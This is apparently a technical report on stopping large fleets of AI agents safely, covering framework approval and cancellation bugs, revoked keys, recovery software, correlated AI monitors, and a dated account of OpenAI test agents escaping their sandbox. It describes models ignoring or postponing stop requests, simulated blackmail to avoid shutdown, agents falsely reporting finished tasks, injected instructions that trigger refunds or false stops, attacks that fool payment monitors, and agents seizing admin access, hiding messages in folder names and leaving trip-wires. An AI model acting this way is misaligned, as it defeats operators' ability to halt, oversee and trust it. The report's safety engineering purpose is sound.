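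Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. The 331 parallel actions due in later steps waited, as did the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by putting the approval request directly before the action it covers and running nothing consequential in the same step as the request.

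When a LangGraph run resumes, the framework restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, as its documentation describes. If that step pays a deposit and then asks a manager for approval, the agent pays the deposit again once the manager approves. Three other frameworks keep the results of completed work instead of repeating it.

**Acting after cancellation.** Software often runs a slow tool, such as a bank transfer, on a *worker thread* so that the rest of the program can continue. Cancelling the run ends the program's wait for the tool but does not end the thread, so the transfer can still go through after the operator sees "cancelled". In all five Python frameworks, tools on worker threads kept running after cancellation. Three of the frameworks stopped tools written in a style that Python can interrupt, but LangGraph.js could not stop even those. An operator cannot tell from a cancel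 button which kind of tool the agent is using.

**Acting after a timeout.** A time limit can fail the way a stop can, when the software stops waiting for a tool but the tool still finishes its work. CrewAI waits past the limit and reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, so developers find the problem before deployment.

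Some companies use a *durable-execution engine*, which records each step so that a task can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known example. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still took effect during an approval pause. A cancelled tool also finished its work unless it regularly checked in with the engine, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those check-ins.

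Khan found 13 user reports of such problems on three public bug trackers. Six concern repeated actions, two cancellation, and five approval requests that run in parallel. None describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding, though an operator might not notice such an action.

### How often real models trigger the failure

A parallel action can bypass an approval only if the model requests several actions at once. Khan connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow and gave them three tasks that had tended to produce such requests.

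| Model | Runs | Action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 (18%) |

Khan's workflow placed the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action leaked every time a model made the triggering combination of requests. The 18% therefore measures how often these models grouped their requests on tasks chosen to encourage such grouping, and is weak evidence of how often companies' own workflows leak.

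The pattern was much rarer on tasks that Khan had not written. On customer-service cases from τ-bench, an independent benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 sets of requests that included a change, neither model combined the change with a harmless lookup, which was the combination in the live experiment. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 sets, and Claude never did. Khan calls the gap in everyday use "latent".

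The models' usual behavior offers weak protection, however, because it depends on the task. When Khan assigned jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also induce simultaneous requests. A hidden instruction in a support ticket led GPT-4o to request a refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs.

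GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may group their requests more or less often. If the purchasing company switches to a model that groups them more often, the same gap could appear in all 10,000 agents on the same day.

### A gate outside the agent software

Khan proposes to fix these failures with SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool makes a payment, it sends the gate the name of the run and an identifier for the payment. The gate replies with a release, a hold or a refusal, and the tool pays only after a release.

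The gate provides four guarantees, one for each requirement. It holds an action until someone decides, keeps refusing an action that the person rejected, and releases each identifier only once per run. It also refuses every request from a cancelled run, including payment requests from a worker thread that survives the cancellation.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the failures disappeared in all six frameworks. In 20 customer-service cases, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of about a millisecond. Khan both designed the gate and ran these tests.

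All four guarantees depend on *complete mediation*, meaning that every action has to pass through the gate. A single tool that a developer forgot to connect can bypass it. To prevent this, Khan used the operating system to block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Tools that act by writing to shared files need further restrictions.

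The gate cannot recall an action it has released, such as a payment request already on its way to the bank. It also treats each phase of a transaction separately, so if a manager approves the authorization of a card payment but rejects the charge, the authorization remains until someone cancels it.

Khan tested the gate on individual runs. In a fleet-wide halt, cancelling every current run would not be enough, because an agent could start a new run under a new name that the gate does not block. The purchasing company could instead stop the whole fleet by shutting down the gate, because the connected tools do not act when they cannot reach it. Like the expiring keys, this design also stops the fleet when the gate crashes. In one test with three copies of the gate, another copy took over within 1.9 seconds of a crash.

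Randomized tests and a mathematical check of the gate's logic found two errors, one of which let the gate release the same action twice. Khan corrected both, but the gate is software and can still fail, so the company should keep its second halt path through the payment provider.

### One order, halted after each step

Even a stop that meets all four requirements can leave a task half-done. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 40 boxes of filters in four steps: it reserves the stock, pays the supplier, books a delivery and notifies the warehouse.

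| Last step completed | What the halt leaves behind | If the agent repeats that step | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve stock | Boxes held for an order nobody has paid for | Supplier may hold 80 boxes | Undo: release the boxes or let the reservation expire |
| Pay | Supplier has the money but no delivery date | Company may pay twice | Offset: request a refund, which may take days or cost a fee |
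| Book delivery | A truck is coming that the warehouse does not expect | Two trucks may come | Undo before pickup; afterwards, offset by returning the goods |
| Notify warehouse | No missing steps, but the order may be wrong | Staff receive a second email | Neither: a correction cannot erase what staff have read or already done |

Undoing a step restores the earlier situation, while offsetting it adds a new action that makes up for some or all of its effect. The payment is the hardest step to handle here, because repeating it means paying twice and a refund only offsets it. If the agent booked the delivery before paying, the company could cancel everything left by a halt after either of the first two steps, though some suppliers may insist on payment first.

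Staff have to decide whether each order was correct before finishing or reversing it. If the halt comes after the payment and the company still wants the filters, booking the delivery and sending the email is easier than arranging a refund. But if the order is one of thousands of duplicates, the company should cancel it.

The halt may also come between two rows of the table, such as after the agent has sent the payment request but before it has received a reply. The bank may have paid, refused or never received the request. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that records each intended action before sending it. If the software crashes before it learns the result, it marks the outcome as unknown. After a restart, it does not send the request again, but it can ask the outside service for a receipt if that service provides one.

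In a large fleet, some agents will always be partway through a task. If each of the 10,000 agents places one order an hour and an order takes 36 seconds, about 100 orders are in progress at any moment. An abrupt halt would leave all 100 unfinished. A controlled stop that accepts no new orders and revokes the keys after a minute would let most of them finish.

### Checkpoints and repeat-safe requests

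A *checkpoint* is a saved record of how far a task has progressed. It lets an agent that has made a payment resume from that point instead of starting again, but making the payment and saving the record are separate steps. If the software crashes between them, the resumed agent pays again if the payment came first, or skips the payment if the save came first.

Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which the software saves two records in no set order. After a crash at exactly the same point, one machine repeated the step and another did not, so a test on one computer may not reveal the fault.

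Unique request identifiers prevent repeated payments. The agent attaches an identifier, such as "order 5127, payment", to its request, and the payment provider stores it. If the same identifier arrives again, the provider does not pay a second time. Engineers call such a request *idempotent*. The resumed agent can then safely resend any request whose outcome is unknown.

This works only if the identifier stays the same when the agent tries again. Khan compares three ways to create one:

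- The developer names the action, as in "order 5127, payment". The name stays the same when the step restarts.
- The software calculates the identifier from the details of the request. It also stays the same, unless the model changes a detail, such as the amount.
- The framework issues a number for each tool call. Some frameworks may issue a new number when they repeat a step, which defeats the purpose.

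If two different orders share an identifier by mistake, the gate rejects the second one, and staff can see the rejection. Creating a new identifier for every attempt is more dangerous, because duplicate orders go through without an error. The company should check how long its payment provider keeps identifiers, since a halt could last longer than that.

If the purchasing company revokes a permission during the halt and then restores its agents from an earlier checkpoint, this could restore the permission too. In Zhang's design, a revocation overrides whatever the checkpoint contains.

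In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. This information can include open commitments, stored credentials and triggers for future actions. They find more research on storing and retrieving it than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

### Compensation and how well it works

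When a halted order is unwanted, the company has to compensate for the completed steps. In 1987, database researchers described a general method for this called a *saga*. It divides a long task into smaller steps, each paired with an action that reverses its effects. If a later step fails, the software runs the reversing actions, usually in the opposite order. For the filters, it would cancel the delivery, request the refund and then release the stock.

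An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer cannot write out every possible reversal beforehand. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that instead logs every tool call, with its inputs and results. When a tool fails, the software first retries it, then asks a model for an alternative tool, and finally reverses the logged actions. It looks up the reversing action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", in the developer's settings or the tool's description. If neither lists one, it asks a model.

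Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary LangGraph agent, an agent with written instructions on recovery, and SagaLLM, which has a model plan the whole task in advance. They wrote three test problems with failures the agents had not been told to expect, and ran each three times.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
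| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is closest to a halted order, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC failed in one of three attempts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in all three with the more advanced GPT-5.4. Three attempts per model are too few to show which model is better, but the failures show that RAC can leave bookings uncancelled.

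On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, RAC succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases and the ordinary agent in 45 to 90%. Perera and colleagues report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than model-based recovery in speed and computing use on complex problems. In the flight problem, however, RAC processed twice as much text as SagaLLM, though it finished in less than half the time.

Compensation can also become excessive. With its limits removed, SagaLLM carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations on the problem with permanent breakdowns before it stopped. The purchasing company should therefore cap the number of refunds and cancellations its software can make without a person's approval.

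If RAC cannot find a reversing action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that prints text on a screen, but wrong for one that sends email. The purchasing company should list the tools with irreversible effects so that staff can handle those cases.

These experiments involved broken tools, and the same recovery method could respond wrongly to a halt. If the company revokes a purchasing key, the agent's next order fails. RAC would probably treat this like any other error, look for another way to place the order and, if it found none, start cancelling earlier orders. Recovery software therefore needs a separate halt signal that makes it stop trying and wait for staff before it reverses anything.

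### When agents build on one another's work

Reversing a task is harder when other agents have acted on its results. Suppose one purchasing agent reserves a supplier's last 40 boxes, and a second agent finds none left and pays a higher price elsewhere. If the company then cancels the first order, the cheaper boxes become available again and the second order turns out to have been unnecessary. The second agent's log shows no error, because its decision was correct at the time.

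Khan describes several such problems in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026). In one example, a travel agent reads a date of June 14 and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. The traveler changes the date to June 21 during that time, and the agent books the wrong flight. In other cases, an agent relies on a result that another agent later withdraws, or actions reach the outside world in an unintended order.

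One remedy is to record what each piece of work depends on and, when a piece is withdrawn, to withdraw the work that depends on it. Khan tried this with models from three families. In all 120 sessions where a supervising agent withdrew its plan, the software prevented other agents from continuing to rely on it. But this approach fails when the dependent work includes an email or a payment, because the software cannot withdraw either.

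Before staff reverse an order, the company should halt every agent that could use its results, because running agents may act on the order while staff are reversing it. The company should also record what each agent reads before acting. The record for the second purchasing agent would then include "no boxes left at supplier A", and staff could search for that text after cancelling the first order.

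### The order in which to stop the parts

Many fleets have *orchestrators*, agents that divide a job and assign the pieces to *sub-agents*. Queues hold work that nobody has started, and scheduled jobs start new work at set times. If the company stops the sub-agents first, an orchestrator may treat their silence as a failure and start replacements. A safer order begins with whatever can do harm directly and then moves to whatever can create new work:

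1. Block new orders at the gate or the payment provider, so that the remaining steps do not have to be fast.
2. Turn off scheduled jobs and any program that automatically restarts stopped agents.
3. Stop the orchestrators.
4. Freeze the queues without deleting their contents, which staff will need to find unfinished orders.
5. Stop the sub-agents, and confirm that each one has stopped.

In a controlled stop, the company would block orders only after the sub-agents had finished their current ones. The orchestrators might be gone by then, so the sub-agents would have to save their results somewhere else.

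Stopping an orchestrator does not reliably stop the agents below it. Khan collected bug reports that include complaints that a cancellation did not reach the deepest active agent. The software therefore needs a record of which agent started which. In Zhang's design, for example, each process keeps a record of its children.

Permissions can also follow this chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which a sub-agent can do only what every agent and person above it in the chain may do. Removing the orchestrator's permission to buy would also remove it from all the sub-agents. If each sub-agent had its own key instead, the company would have to revoke every key. Tallam tested the part of the software that makes these permission decisions, but not a complete system with live agents.

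To restart, the company can reverse the order. Staff first resolve the unfinished orders, then start a few sub-agents and check their work, and turn on the scheduled jobs last. They should also remove outdated requests from the queues, because a warehouse that ran short during the halt may have bought its supplies elsewhere.

### How long a revoked key keeps working

An agent can sometimes keep using a key after it is revoked, because large cloud providers store permissions on many servers and a change takes time to reach them all. Joe Leon, a researcher at Aikido Security, deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports that some servers rejected a key within seconds while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes. The median over ten trials was about 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google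 API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*.

Google tells users that deletion is immediate, and users cannot speed it up or confirm that it is complete. PPC Land (2026) adds that checks several weeks later were meant to rule out a temporary network problem. Google closed the report as "won't fix".

Other credentials stop working much sooner. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* describes a blogger's small tests on four services. The last column of the table shows how many orders the purchasing fleet could still place if each agent placed one order per hour and every request got through.

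| Credential | How long it kept working | Possible orders after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | Median 16 minutes, up to 23 | 2,700 to 3,800 |
| Microsoft Azure user | 9 to 14 seconds | 25 to 39 |
| Alibaba Cloud user | About 7 seconds | 19 |
| Google service account | About 5 seconds | 14 |
| Amazon Web Services user | About 4 seconds | 11 |

Most of the shorter times come from only one or two trials, so they are not safe upper limits. Microsoft documents delays of up to 15 minutes, long enough for 2,500 orders. The two Google results show that the delay can depend more on the type of credential than on the provider.

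Ordinary retries make the delay worse, because an agent that gets an error from one server may try again and reach another that still accepts the key.

The blogger also gave the test accounts permission to manage users. On Google Cloud and Azure, the disabled account switched itself back on during the delay. A maintenance agent that automatically restores missing permissions could do the same by accident. The purchasing agents' keys should therefore not allow changes to any account or permission.

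With a Google API key, the purchasing company's worst-case response would take 38 minutes: 5 for the monitor, 10 for the manager and 23 for the key to stop working. That is less than half of the two hours before suppliers ship, but the company would need a faster block, at the payment provider or the gate, for agents that make instant payments. In its halt tests, the company should keep sending harmless requests with the revoked key until every server has refused them for several minutes.

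## Experiments on models that resist a stop and monitors that err together

Khan's basic stop tests involved no AI model, but when a stop arrives as a message, the result depends on how the model responds. The model may read the order and finish something else first, which is a different kind of failure from a shutdown valve sticking. Plant engineers also rely on separate sensors making mostly independent errors, an assumption that may not hold when the sensors are AI models.

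### Why an agent might continue

Almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it doesn't fear it. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A purchasing agent with half an order left to place has the same reason on a smaller scale.

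*ShutdownMod* cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In simulations that Anthropic reported in 2025, models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. These scenarios were artificial. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, states that the company had seen no such behavior in real deployments.

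*The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without malicious instructions or malfunctions, and found that harmful decisions were still common. Their frequency varied with the model, the motive and the type of risk. The tests covered several kinds of harmful decision, so they do not measure how many agents would resist a stop.

### What models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* directly measures how models respond to a request to stop. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work at a random point, adds the request and records what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the operator. The experiment tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests.

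The models failed to comply in 0.8% of software-repair tests, 3.6% of command-line tests and 1.4% of tests on recordings of real developers' sessions. The table gives the command-line results. In the last column, the stop request came from a file or query result that the agent read while working, so stopping was an error.

| Model | Ignored a stop it could verify | Ignored a stop it could not verify | Obeyed a planted stop |
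|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

At these rates, a verifiable stop message to 10,000 agents would leave about 30 running if they used GPT-5.6-Sol and 1,170 if they used Qwen.

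The signature check greatly increased compliance for most models, which suggests that doubt about the sender explains much of the non-compliance. It does not explain all of it, because 61% of the failures to comply in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. The most common reason models gave in these cases was that the task came first, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

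The wording of the request also matters. When one request warned that the agent had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop, Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". With signatures available, the request that said the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three sets of recordings. This fits Russell's argument, because cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it. The purchasing company's stop message should say that the agents' orders are cancelled and give no reason that sounds like a deadline.

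Agents seldom said that they were ignoring a request they could not verify. In 77% of those cases, they kept running without formally postponing or refusing the stop. A company that counted only refusals would miss most of the agents still running.

### How far the tests apply to real use

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's simulations, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. For *ShutdownMod*, two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. Their scores averaged 0.95 for the software repairs and 0.98 for the command-line tasks, so the non-compliance rates on both may be too low. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of real use.

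The tests also covered only software work, and the researchers blocked the commands that models proposed after the request. A model that answered "stop" counted as compliant, but nobody checked whether a process would have ended. The tests gave agents no chance to prevent the request from being sent. The results show how often models obey a stop request that reaches them, but whether a halt will work depends on more than that.

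*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer simulations of other behavior, in which advanced models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. A company cannot rule out unexpected behavior during a halt just because its model obeys ordinary stop requests.

### Agents that stop for anyone

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and obey a stop request from someone with no authority to give one. Gemini ignored few genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored all 32 planted requests, but also nearly half the genuine ones it could not verify. Only DeepSeek kept both errors fairly low. All the planted requests used the wording that models obeyed most often in genuine requests, so other wordings might have stopped fewer agents.

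For a fleet, each such stop is a spurious trip that an outsider can cause. If the purchasing agents read suppliers' documents, one supplier could halt them by including a false stop order. Training a model to obey stop orders more readily would make this worse unless the model could also verify who issued them.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines. Some followed instructions from people who were not their owners. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program to protect a secret, and it did not reliably verify that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed, so an agent's message that it has stopped is weak evidence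 that it has.

### Asking an agent to stop and revoking its access

Revoking a key works regardless of what the model outputs. A message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent receives it and the model obeys. If 80% of agents receive the message and 70% of those obey, only 56% stop.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures the second of these steps. Agents are given harmful tasks on the web, and the second page each agent visits contains a message meant to make it stop. The tests include 550 harmful requests, four kinds of message and several models, one of which had its safety training removed.

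Lee and colleagues exclude agents that refuse a harmful task before seeing the message from their main measure. For example, if 40 of 100 agents refuse first and 30 stop immediately on reading the message, the message's success rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. This result is an upper limit because every remaining agent is certain to see the message. Outside the benchmark, an agent might never visit the page or might drop the message from a long text.

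Even under these favorable conditions, the messages stopped agents only some of the time, and how often they worked depended strongly on the model. Lee and colleagues also ran 250 harmless tasks and found that all four messages stopped agents doing legitimate work too.

Such messages could still help someone who has no control over the agents. Hugging Face, for example, had no key it could revoke to stop OpenAI's agents. The purchasing company controls its agents' keys and should rely on revoking them. It can also send a message so that cooperative agents record their unfinished orders before they lose access.

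Resistance still matters after revocation, because an agent whose order fails may try another route. The company therefore has to block every account and tool its agents can use to make purchases.

Conitzer discusses removing the motive for resistance by making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent would work inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with a shutdown button just outside it. It would do its assigned work if it couldn't reach the button, but an agent capable enough to be dangerous would get out and press it.

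This would make the agent trigger its own halt, but Conitzer lists several problems. The agent might take harmful steps to make sure it stayed off, and its training might not give it the intended goal. Its operators might also respond to each shutdown by restarting it with a stronger enclosure, much as plant staff might bypass an interlock after repeated false trips. Here, though, the shutdowns would be genuine warnings.

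### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

If agents may not cooperate, someone has to notice when their access should be revoked. Companies increasingly give this job to AI monitors, and a second monitor helps only by catching what the first one misses. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they proposed running several separately written programs and accepting the majority's answer.

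*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

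Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program failed 323 times, and each time a program from the other university failed on the same input.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For instance, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

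The result applies to one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence can overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

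More testing cannot always show whether monitors fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. The purchasing company has the same difficulty with shared faults that occur in fewer than one in a thousand halts.

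### Errors that language models share

Language models have more in common than the students did, since they often learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

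Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing a weak monitor with a better one may therefore make its errors more like those of the other monitors. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another and found that each overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A monitor built on the same model as the purchasing agents could likewise approve a mistaken order because it would have made the same mistake.

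These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A monitor that only decides whether to raise an alarm can miss an emergency in just one way, so the figures do not directly give the chance that two monitors miss the same emergency. The important measure for monitors is how often they are wrong on the same cases.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured this for programs in a modern version of the 1986 experiment, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems in five programming languages. Majority voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With three solutions, the share was 43%, or 27% if all three came from the same model. Changing the models' instructions made almost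 no difference.

The next table applies the shares for three solutions to the purchasing company's rule that two of three monitors must agree, with each monitor missing 10% of emergencies. The calculation assumes that monitoring resembles programming in this respect, which nobody has established.

| Monitors | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% |
| Three, all using the same model | 8.1% |
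| Three, mostly using different models | 6.9% |
| Three with fully independent errors | 2.8% |

Other results on combining models are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared errors also contributed, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Letting any one monitor trigger a halt would allow a correct minority to stop the agents, but it would also cause more false alarms.

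*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more favorable experiment, in which voting among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It recommends using models from different developers but warns that their independence must be measured again whenever one is updated.

### Monitors that read the same record

Different models can fail together if they rely on the same false information. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small monitors from four model families that decide whether to approve a payment. Each monitor checked the payment against one of three records. Every attack that reliably made monitors approve a fraud came through one of these records and misled only the monitors that read it.

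Zanolini therefore compared rules that count monitors' votes with rules that count the different records the monitors read. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no better at stopping fraud. The purchasing company might get more protection from a single model family that reads the order log, the bank's records and the suppliers' confirmations than from three models that all read the same order log, which could count as one monitor.

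Even with separate records, one attack made so many monitors reject a correct payment that the only approvals left came from monitors using a single record. After that, no rule for combining the twelve monitors' verdicts could both approve every correct payment and block every fraud. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment details with fixed rules solved this problem for all the attacks tested. Zanolini's results apply to payments whose details can be checked against independent records, and other attacks might succeed.

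The purchasing company can measure how often its monitors miss the same faults by replaying 200 known faults to each. If two monitors each miss 20 and their errors are independent, about 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 faults would get past both. If 12 get past both, the pair misses 6% of the faults instead of 1%, and the company should use 6% in its calculations until it updates either model.

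## Case reports of halted AI models and agents

In June and July 2026, two AI companies had to stop systems that were already running, and both later published accounts with dates. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours of a government order. OpenAI took ten days after its alert to shut down the last known copy of a model whose agents had broken into another company's servers.

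### OpenAI's halt, day by day

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access. They could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *Inference* means running a model to produce output, and a *model checkpoint* is a saved version of a model.

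| Date | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff advised did not need to stop | The run, and the control over Artifactory that agents had gained a day earlier |
| July 5 | Took Artifactory offline after it crashed, and revoked the agents' credentials | The models |
| July 7 | Resumed the tests with a rebuilt Artifactory | Other flaws in Artifactory |
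| July 11–13 | Did not notice agents breaking into Hugging Face | The agents' access, until Hugging Face cut it off on July 13 |
| July 19 | Received an alert and began stopping ExploitGym runs | Accounts and files that agents had created |
| July 20 | Blocked the test entirely, cut network access and removed the accounts | Other work using the same models |
| July 23 | Reported all work with the main model's family shut down | At least one checkpoint |
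| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| July 29 | Found and shut down that checkpoint, which had little traffic | Nothing known |

### The decision not to stop

The first warning came even earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet.

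On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections for a way in. The responders correctly identified the message board and the test behind it, but on-call staff advised against stopping the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The alarm may have been easy to dismiss because a port sweep looks like normal work in a hacking test, but the agents' job was to attack their assigned targets, not OpenAI's research network.

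A week later, on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. While restoring it, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control. An accidental shutdown had similarly exposed the malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant. The leaders handling the incident still did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June.

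### A restart with the same model

Staff blocked the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet through a different weakness. They also started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names.

Rebuilding Artifactory had erased the old messages, but the main model and the tasks were unchanged. OpenAI had trained the model while the first message board existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them before the restart might have eliminated much of the reason to cheat.

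The same could happen to the purchasing company if it halted its agents, repaired its ordering system and then restarted the same model on the same impossible orders.

The trigger threshold also applies to a decision to restart. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. Suppose another week of investigation before the restart would have cost $200,000 and prevented the second breakout. At the low end of the estimate, waiting was better if the chance of another breakout exceeded about 5%. Including the harm to Hugging Face would lower that threshold. Staff could not have known these costs on July 7, but they knew that agents had just taken control of an internal service.

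The protections also weren't independent, because the barriers meant to keep the agents away from one another and from the internet both depended on Artifactory. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, and the service could reach the internet. Flaws in Artifactory therefore defeated both barriers, a common-cause failure. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and then removed the service from that environment, so the company no longer had to find every flaw in it.

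### Five and a half hours on July 19

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents kept gaining access:

| Time (UTC) | What agents did |
|---|---|
| 14:43 | Stole credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Took full control of one of the servers underlying Artifactory |
| 16:48 | Created an Artifactory administrator account |
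| 17:00 | Took over connections that other agents in the test were using |

The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them, but a slow halt can give agents time to reach the monitoring that the halt depends on.

Agents whose runs had already ended had left a stolen signing key, and code to forge credentials with it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the system could read. On July 19, agents using a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, also describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to send information to the message board after their runs ended.

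Stopping an agent therefore does not stop everything it started. The administrator account from 16:48 existed until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after staff began stopping the runs. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Before restarting its agents after a halt, the purchasing company should search for and remove any accounts, keys and scheduled jobs they created.

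### Ten days to find every copy

OpenAI widened its halt in stages, stopping the test, then cutting the network, then shutting down the models. Stopping only the test would have left the main model running in other work, and shutting down only that model would have missed the agents that used a different one on July 19.

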